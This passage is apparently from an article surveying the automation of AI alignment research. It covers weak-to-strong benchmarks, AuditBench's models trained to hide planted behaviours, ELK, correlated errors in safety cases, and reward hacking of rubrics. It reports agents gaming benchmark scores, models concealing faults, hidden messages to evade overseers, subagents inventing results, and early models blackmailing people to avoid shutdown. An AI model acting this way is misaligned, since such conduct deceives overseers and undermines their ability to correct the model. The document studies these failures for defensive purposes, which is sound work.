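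Above a certain point, higher scores also meant little. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked all the successful methods and audited four of them with Petri, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
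| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The mid-ranked methods achieved almost all of the improvement, and their small differences from the top methods could be due to chance. This resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where a proxy keeps rising after the true value has stopped rising. However, eight methods are too few to show whether the gains stop or only slow down, and Petri is also a proxy.

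The study also included a case closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising that audit's score directly, and the audit covered only ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

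### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

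The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw every score. On three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A few rounds of revision might have changed that.

Choosing the best of many noisy results also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

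In another test, agents that started with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that ideas are not what limits progress on problems like these, which can be scored within about an hour.

The monitor detected less cheating than in April, which may mean the agents cheated less. It flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The design had removed some opportunities to cheat. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't extract labels one at a time. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might succeed more often.

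### Hiding a fault and scoring the search

Both studies measure failures that researchers already know how to look for. An auditor also has to find problems that nobody has described. Researchers can score this skill by planting a problem, because they then know the correct answer (the ground truth).

Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. A game like this needs new players each time, because people who have seen the answer can't play again.

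AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which researchers can restart with no memory of the answer.

1. The researchers choose one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.
2. They train a model to behave this way, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour.
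3. They train the model not to admit the behaviour when someone asks.
4. An investigating agent questions the model, with or without extra tools, and submits ten guesses.
5. Another model checks whether any of the guesses matches the planted behaviour.

The 56 models cover each behaviour with two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to conceal it. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool gives the model many unfinished texts to continue outside the usual chat format, where it is less likely to hide what it has learned. Another tool makes the model write the user's next message. With this tool, the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

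The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group, trained on example conversations and with the stronger training in concealment, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Some tools did harm. One that was meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

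### Training on planted faults

Planted faults can also supply training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models. This gave them a correct description of each model's behaviour, which they used to train a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached to AuditBench's models, the investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench now gives 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be about one percentage point.

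Adding the same weights to a copy of the model from the 2025 game raised the number of planted habits it disclosed from 2 to 16, out of 52. The model never disclosed the objective behind the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor who read its answers would have learned about many separate habits but could still have missed their common cause.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports higher success rates, about 83–91%, for a tool that shifts a model's internal activity towards honesty. Those figures cover only models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found such models easier to audit.

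These numbers are hard to apply to a real audit because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model has something to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often an auditor would accuse a normal model. False alarms were a problem when Shenoy and colleagues looked for models that deliberately hide their abilities. Their method reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from the two models that did it, and in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't.

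The planted answer can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did, but that is a weaker standard. If a model hardly ever shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who correctly reports this gets no credit.

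The greatest uncertainty is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. Success on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would find natural misalignment. Failure is more informative, because an auditor who misses a simple planted habit probably can't be relied on to find a subtler one.

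### Do these scores measure alignment?

Leike, who also worked on the April experiment, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment. PGR measures progress in supervising stronger models, automated auditing measures how well commercial models behave, and automated attacks measure how well developers can control an untrustworthy model. For other areas, he suggests writing detailed marking criteria and revising them until they are hard to cheat.

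One reader objected that researchers can calculate PGR, but that it doesn't reflect the hard problem they are trying to study. The experiments do differ from that problem in important ways, since researchers know the correct labels and can see when a method has failed. People supervising a system far more capable than themselves would not have those labels, and the system might have reasons to mislead them. The student model in the experiments, which has four billion weights and compares chat responses, has no such reasons, and the score would not change if it did.

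The transfer results support Leike's view for failures that people can already recognise. In the August study, improvements on several benchmarks carried over to new benchmarks, unscripted conversations and somewhat larger models. This is real progress on alignment, and agents made it quickly and cheaply. The results also show that a score on one test can be almost useless for predicting results on other tests of the same failure.

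They support the objection more strongly for PGR. Anthropic hopes that a general method for learning from weak teachers would let developers train AI systems to judge research that people find hard to judge. The method would have to work on tasks where nobody can calculate PGR. So far, the best method lost half its score when moved from chat responses to programs, another made the student worse, and the only trial on a commercial model showed no clear gain. A trial of the 0.97 method on several large models would be better evidence, but it would still use tasks with known answers.

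Leike accepts part of this. He writes that once people can no longer understand what models do, improving them would feel like optimising a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". But he argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a trustworthy AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they can still read and understand its work. If he is right, PGR doesn't have to predict what happens with far more capable systems. But someone has to judge whether the system's research is good, including the parts that have no score.

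## The parts of alignment research that resist scoring

### How people judge research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research into three domains by how people can judge its quality.

- In "number go up" work, people ask whether a measurement improved. Lowering a language model's loss is the standard example, and raising PGR is another.
- In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and what an experiment really showed. These questions need judgement, but further experiments and mathematical checks expose many of the mistakes.
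- In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue about it. Philosophy and predictions about the long-term future are examples.

The division depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

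Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and then measured how they behave on unrelated tasks. Such experiments are in some ways easier than biology, because researchers can see and change everything inside a model and repeat experiments quickly. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could learn this work about as readily as they could learn physics or biology. He is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes working out how future systems might become dangerous, judging plans that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases. People have a poor record of settling such questions. Alignment researchers even disagree about which existing research is good, so a developer who wants an AI to match the top experts must first decide who those experts are.

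One reader called the three domains an unnecessary distraction, because all that matters is how easily people can verify progress. The reader argued that a few perceptive scientists often work out the truth early from indirect evidence, then collect stronger and stronger evidence until everyone else has to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, the reader said, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but answered that people also need to know what makes verification easy. He thinks experiments and formal methods explain much of it.

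Alignment research can be hard to verify for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. The exact boundaries between these reasons may still be unimportant.

### What a model knows and what people would believe

One of Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research concerns facts hidden inside a model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's many sensors and machines. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

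Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This is the "latent knowledge" in the title. More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable AI might find actions that fool those too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To train it, developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and know the right answers. They reward the reporter for giving those answers and hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault.

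Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

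| Situation | Where the diamond is | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the weak AI locks the door in time | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Training: the weak AI clumsily blocks the camera and a thief gets in | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a strong AI feeds the camera a false picture | Stolen | Stolen | In the vault |

The training score depends only on the first two rows, where the answers are the same, so it can't favour the translator. But it can favour the simulator. Suppose a trick fools the people who label the training videos into giving the wrong answer for 10 videos out of 1,000. The simulator predicts their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator gives the correct answers and matches only 990.

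In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train the translator instead of the simulator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them. It also described a way each main type of proposal could fail.

Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the real state of the world. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, the simulator gives the same answer both times, while the translator gives different answers. But a simulator could also vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video, using the predictor's internal numbers as its source of randomness. Its answers would then differ between the two cases without being true.

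Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes of answer. If a thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt, eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "in the vault", while the translator says "stolen" every time. This approach assumes that a small change in the predictor's internal state means a small change in the world. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" would be a small change with a large effect, and a truthful reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly.

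A third group of entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task, since true information is usually more useful than a person's mistaken belief. But the reporter could pass hidden messages to the other AI, for instance through its choice of words, while giving people false answers.

ARC looks for the worst case, so it rejects a method if it can conceive of one failure. Its counterexamples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural thing for a model to learn. Researchers can investigate this by planting facts that they know and the labelers don't. The result would apply to facts that can be planted, but researchers have no confirmed answer to compare with the reporter's when the question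 is whether a model is secretly planning to seize power. Such a model would also try to influence what people believe.

### Tests that would be too dangerous to run

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, suggests that if people could be confident that AI systems never deceived them, they could ask a system whether it would take power from people if it had the chance. Without that confidence, the direct way to find out is to give the system the chance, which is a test nobody can run.

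The essay compares this to *King Lear*. Lear judges his daughters by how they behave while he is king, and learns what two of them really think of him only after he has given up the throne. Carmakers have an easier problem. They can crash test cars and drive them on quiet roads. The faults these tests miss usually cause a limited number of accidents, and the company can then recall the model and correct the design.

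Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* draws a conclusion from this about the speed of research. Capabilities research also includes fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a research idea is good. Nobody can score the idea just by reading it, but a good one eventually improves a model's benchmark results. Nobody can say exactly what makes a good document on company culture either, but a company can see whether its profits rise. A reckless developer could reward an AI for raising a company's value by any legal means. The feedback would be slow and some attempts would go badly, but the developer could probably survive several failures and learn from them.

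Alignment researchers have no equivalent feedback, since people might not be able to recover from a failed test of a superintelligent system. If AI systems automate both kinds of research, capabilities could therefore improve faster than alignment. In Griffin's view, people need to know how to align systems of a given ability by the time such systems exist, so automated alignment research could fail even if the problem is solvable. He claims only that capabilities developers can get their feedback safely, not that automating their research is safe, since it may produce a dangerous system.

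Carlsmith takes some comfort in capabilities researchers having evaluation problems too. Businesses want AI systems that can design products or plan a strategy, so companies will spend heavily on learning to judge such work, and alignment researchers can use any methods they find. But he cautions that a flaw in a safety case could do far more harm than a flaw in a product plan. He adds that the methods may arrive too late, because a developer might automate capabilities research first and turn to other sciences only after building much more dangerous systems.

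Griffin suggests that the disagreement may depend on how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and on how gradually models will change. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about the second question. A commenter on Griffin's note found it reassuring that progress so far has been continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. But evidence gathered while people can still correct a system doesn't show what it would do once they couldn't.

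Another commenter pointed out that even if researchers produced a sound argument that a system was safe, government ministers and company directors might not be able to follow it. They would be like the American army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Different experts could each vouch for one part of the argument, such as the mathematics or the computer engineering. The commenter would not "bet the world" on this, and one reason for doubt is that the conclusion can be wrong even when every part is right.

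### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues examine how this could happen in an overall safety assessment. They imagine a series of AI systems in which each helps researchers assess the next. The assessment has to combine many indirect studies into one estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, and that estimate can be badly wrong even if none of the studies contains an error.

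Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, assessors think a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. They have ten studies. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and a scheming model with probability 0.3, so each pass makes scheming three times less likely relative to safety. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 to 1 to

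(0.3 / 0.9)^10 = 1 / 59,049

which is a risk of about 0.0017%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the studies can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and a scheming model also passes each one with probability 0.9. The probabilities of ten passes are then:

safe model: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

scheming model: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349

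risk: 0.0349 / (0.0349 + 0.349) ≈ 9%

The results are the same, but the risk is more than 5,000 times higher. Further studies of the same kind barely reduce it.

| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Variety helps much more than quantity. If five of the ten studies relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the risk after ten passes would be about 1.1%. An AI system that can produce a hundred studies in a week therefore adds little if it designs them all the same way.

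The calculation is easy only because the example states the shared assumption and how likely it is to fail. In a real assessment, people may know neither. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors would be correlated. The AIs doing the research may be copies of one model, trained on the same data with the same graders. The people who review their work share biases, and the studies use the same concepts and methods.

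Comparing studies two at a time would miss some connections. Suppose three studies each have an even chance of being right, but the third is right only when exactly one of the first two is right. Any two of them look unrelated. Someone who treated all three as independent would calculate a one in eight chance that they were all right, but this could never happen.

New abilities in a model can also link the errors of different studies. Suppose several studies assume that a model can't influence how training changes its weights. If the next model learns to exert that influence, which researchers call gradient hacking, all those studies would become unreliable at once, and the old estimate of how closely their errors were linked would be wrong too.

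Assessors could try to avoid the problem by relying on a few key studies, but they would then have to trust whoever chose the studies, which might be an AI. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing networks of the probabilities that connect each claim to its evidence. With these networks, people can do calculations like the one above for a large assessment, but they can include only the connections they have thought of.

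### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

The calculation assumed that each study was correct within its scope. But research can also contain mistakes that neither its authors nor its reviewers notice, especially in hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, although they had no direct evidence for it. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Later work usually corrects such mistakes in science. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment researchers may have to be right before later work can correct them.

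Mistakes in AI-generated research will probably be harder to find than mistakes in human research. An AI might include the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. AI systems may also invent new measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every later study that tried to improve scores on it.

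Training on human approval makes this worse in a less obvious way. Suppose an AI's reports contain 100 mistakes and reviewers would notice 90 of them. Training against the reviewers' complaints might remove those 90 and leave the other 10. The reports would be much better, but reviewers would find nothing wrong, so a clean review would no longer show that a report was free of mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this conclusion but don't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes made by AI or by people. Their conclusion also doesn't imply that research done by AI would be worse overall, since a system might make far fewer mistakes than people do. Still, developers have found it hard to train models on such tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on helping people judge AI work focused on them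 for much of 2025. The company didn't know why, but its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers.

### When agents had to choose the experiments

The agents that raised PGR had a specific score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that don't come with a score. They used the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

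One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data is receiving data unlike what it saw before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on Opus usage, additional GPU credit, and internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and get AI reviews of its drafts.

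The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

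The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

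AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. The reviewing agent never recommended accepting either paper, and it criticised the hand-picked data as the human experts did. But it listed the decisive problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They usually responded by adding qualifications and claiming less rather than designing a better experiment. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

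The agents did not cheat in any significant way. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found that the agents dropped attractive claims their results didn't support. Their subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught this each time. The papers failed for a different reason than the tricks with PGR did, so preventing reward hacking would not have prevented their failure.

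A more accurate reviewer might help, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use one as a reward in training. But their experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Human reviewers are not very reliable either. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

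Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent found more realistic data but used up its model budget in just over two days. It again tested its ideas too weakly and contributed nothing new.

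The experiment couldn't include Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The results are therefore good evidence of a weakness in the systems tested, but they don't establish a limit on later ones. The agents misjudged what evidence would settle a question, which matters for safety assessments because an assessor has to make the same kind of judgment about a new model.

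### How much people can still check

Leike expects that people can work around such weaknesses. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that his team spends only a small part of its alignment research time on decisions based on research taste. Agents could try many ideas, including bad ones, and people could pick the interesting findings and have agents replicate them many times. Developers could also train models on examples of good research taste. Even if none of this worked, automating the engineering would let human researchers do much more.

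The last point fits the shadow evaluations well, since engineering is the part the agents could do. The share of time spent on taste is less reassuring, because a quick decision can determine whether a study is worth anything, as the choice of data did in both rejected papers. Replication would show whether a result was due to chance, but replications that all used the same unsuitable data would repeat the same mistake.

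One reader of Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field relying on copies of one model would lose this because the copies would share errors. The reader also said that people can't just separate out the fuzzy parts of a project and check those, because judgement enters everywhere, including how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Another participant in the discussion agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time. If they saw a mistake recur, they could change the agents' instructions to prevent it. This participant also argued that most of the small judgements don't matter much.

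That may well be true, but reviewers still have to find the decisive judgements. Suppose a project contains 1,000 judgements, five of which could overturn its conclusion, and a reviewer has time to check 50. A reviewer who chose them at random would find a decisive one in only about one project in four. One who knew where to look could check all five and have time left over. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations found many of the important faults but didn't rank them well, so a human expert might have needed only a short time with its list to see what was wrong. It is unclear how well this would work for research that people understand less well.

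Carlsmith also notes that people may have much less evidence of an AI's honesty than of a colleague's, so they need to check the AI's work more strictly. An employer who checks an employee's code might find most accidental errors but few deliberately hidden ones. That is often good enough, because the employer has other reasons to think the employee is honest. The ability of whoever produced the work matters too. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one, but a superintelligent suspect could invent one too.

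He is optimistic mainly because experiments can improve people's ability to judge conceptual work. If AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, they could run a very large number of these experiments. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help let those people spot them. They could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. They could also build a simulated society, have a model predict its future, and then run the simulation to check the prediction.

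These experiments cover only mistakes that researchers know how to make and futures that arrive soon or that a computer can simulate. Researchers would therefore learn more from a method's failure than from its success, as with the planted faults in AuditBench.

Carlsmith also thinks people may not need many conceptual breakthroughs to build the AI that Leike hopes for, one that matches human alignment researchers, just as they may not need much physics to build an AI that can do it. But they would still need a safety case for that AI, and he accepts that making one is partly conceptual work, because it means combining very different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much AI help, but he doesn't assume it.

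## Training methods for tasks without a complete objective

Developers who can't score a safety case or a research plan directly can still train a model on a substitute for that score. They can ask people which of two answers is better, have another model mark answers against a checklist, make two models argue in front of a judge, or train on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over.

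### Human preference

Preference training uses comparisons in place of a written criterion.

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number r that predicts such choices.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the first model's average r, without a person reading the new answers.

The usual formula for the second step is

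P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is calculated as in next-word prediction, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

Training without a complete objective works for behaviour that people recognise when they see it. In tests, several early reasoning models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained against this with example answers, practice prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. According to *Alignment is not solved*, such behaviour has been essentially absent since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

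A reward model also learns whatever else affects people's choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and labellers' biases. These are a minor problem when people usually choose the right answer, but they matter far more on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's errors lean in one direction.

Suppose people compare a correct analysis with a wrong but more persuasive one, and choose the correct one only 40% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong analysis 0.41 higher. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove the gap. Taking a majority vote makes the error more likely. If 101 people vote independently, the majority picks the correct analysis about 2% of the time. If each person were right 60% of the time,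 the majority would be right 98% of the time.

Researchers imitate this problem with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong in half the cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard the adviser. When the adviser disagreed with what a person already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate. Consultancy probably exaggerates the danger, because researchers tell the adviser to defend so many wrong answers. A model trained on approval isn't told to do this, but its training doesn't reward correct answers over wrong ones when people can't tell them apart.

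Bowkis and colleagues list some direct ways to improve people's judgement, such as choosing and training the judges, making agents point out their most important decisions, and having experts revise their opinions in structured rounds. They expect these methods to help but not to be enough.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits one vague judgement into several yes-or-no items, each with a weight. A model, the grader, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the score is

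R = total weight of the satisfied items / total weight of all items

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI give essential rubric items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items about common mistakes have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake.

In an invented example, an AI agent switched off its own activity log, and another model has to review the transcript. The rubric has three items.

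| Item | Weight | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the step where the agent switched off the log | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes the relevant lines | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Accuses the agent of nothing it didn't do | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 1.9 / 2.6 = 0.73 | 1.7 / 2.6 = 0.65 |

If the rubric writer had forgotten the third item, Review A would score 0.59 and Review B would score 1. Training would then favour a reviewer that makes false accusations, even though every remaining item is sensible.

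Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 rubric items for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded a small model's answers during training. The best results came from showing the grader the rubric and asking for one overall mark, instead of adding up weighted marks for each item. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

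A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What guided the marks during training | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

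A model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as people's, but it does better when it has a good reference answer to work from, and nobody has one for whether a new AI system is safe. The HealthBench gains may also be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the main tests, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading errors would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA is smaller, but it is more trustworthy because the correct answers are known.

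In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to writing research plans, a task much closer to alignment work. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten features of a good plan. The model being trained saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of it graded its plans against the ten features. A plan got credit for a feature only if the relevant part also met seven general requirements, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

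Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and found it sounder in 72.5%. But they found it clearer in only 43.7% and more feasible in 36.4%. The grader was poor at judging whether a plan wasted effort, so training made the plans more complicated. The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research, but nobody carried out the plans to check.

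After about 120 training steps, the grader's marks kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising. Goel and colleagues used the stronger model's marks to choose an earlier version. They note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to consult and would need human experts instead. A further limitation for alignment research is that a plan graded with a rubric from a published paper earns credit for including what the paper's authors thought of, but not for noticing something they missed.

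### How models game a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates mistakes by the grader from omissions in the rubric. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results. The researchers counted the rubric items that a model had just learned to satisfy, according to its grader, but that all three checkers rejected.

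| Grader | Subject | Newly credited items that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% during training |
| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Most of the apparent late progress with the weak grader was therefore false. The grader typically erred by accepting answers that met only part of an item, treating implied claims as stated, and accepting statements on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. *Rubrics as Rewards* had used the weak grader.

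A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after medical training that used the strong grader. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

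Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused the decline, but they didn't test it by changing the weights. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. Software tests and formal specifications have the same weakness, and a rubric for a safety assessment would probably have it too. An AI could earn most of the marks by discussing every recognised danger, even if its conclusions were wrong.

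The checkers were models, so they may share errors with each other and with the graders. On individual rubric items, they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but that doesn't establish how reliable their overall preferences were. In the research-planning study, human experts preferred the trained model, but the researchers in that study had limited the length of the plans and stopped training early.

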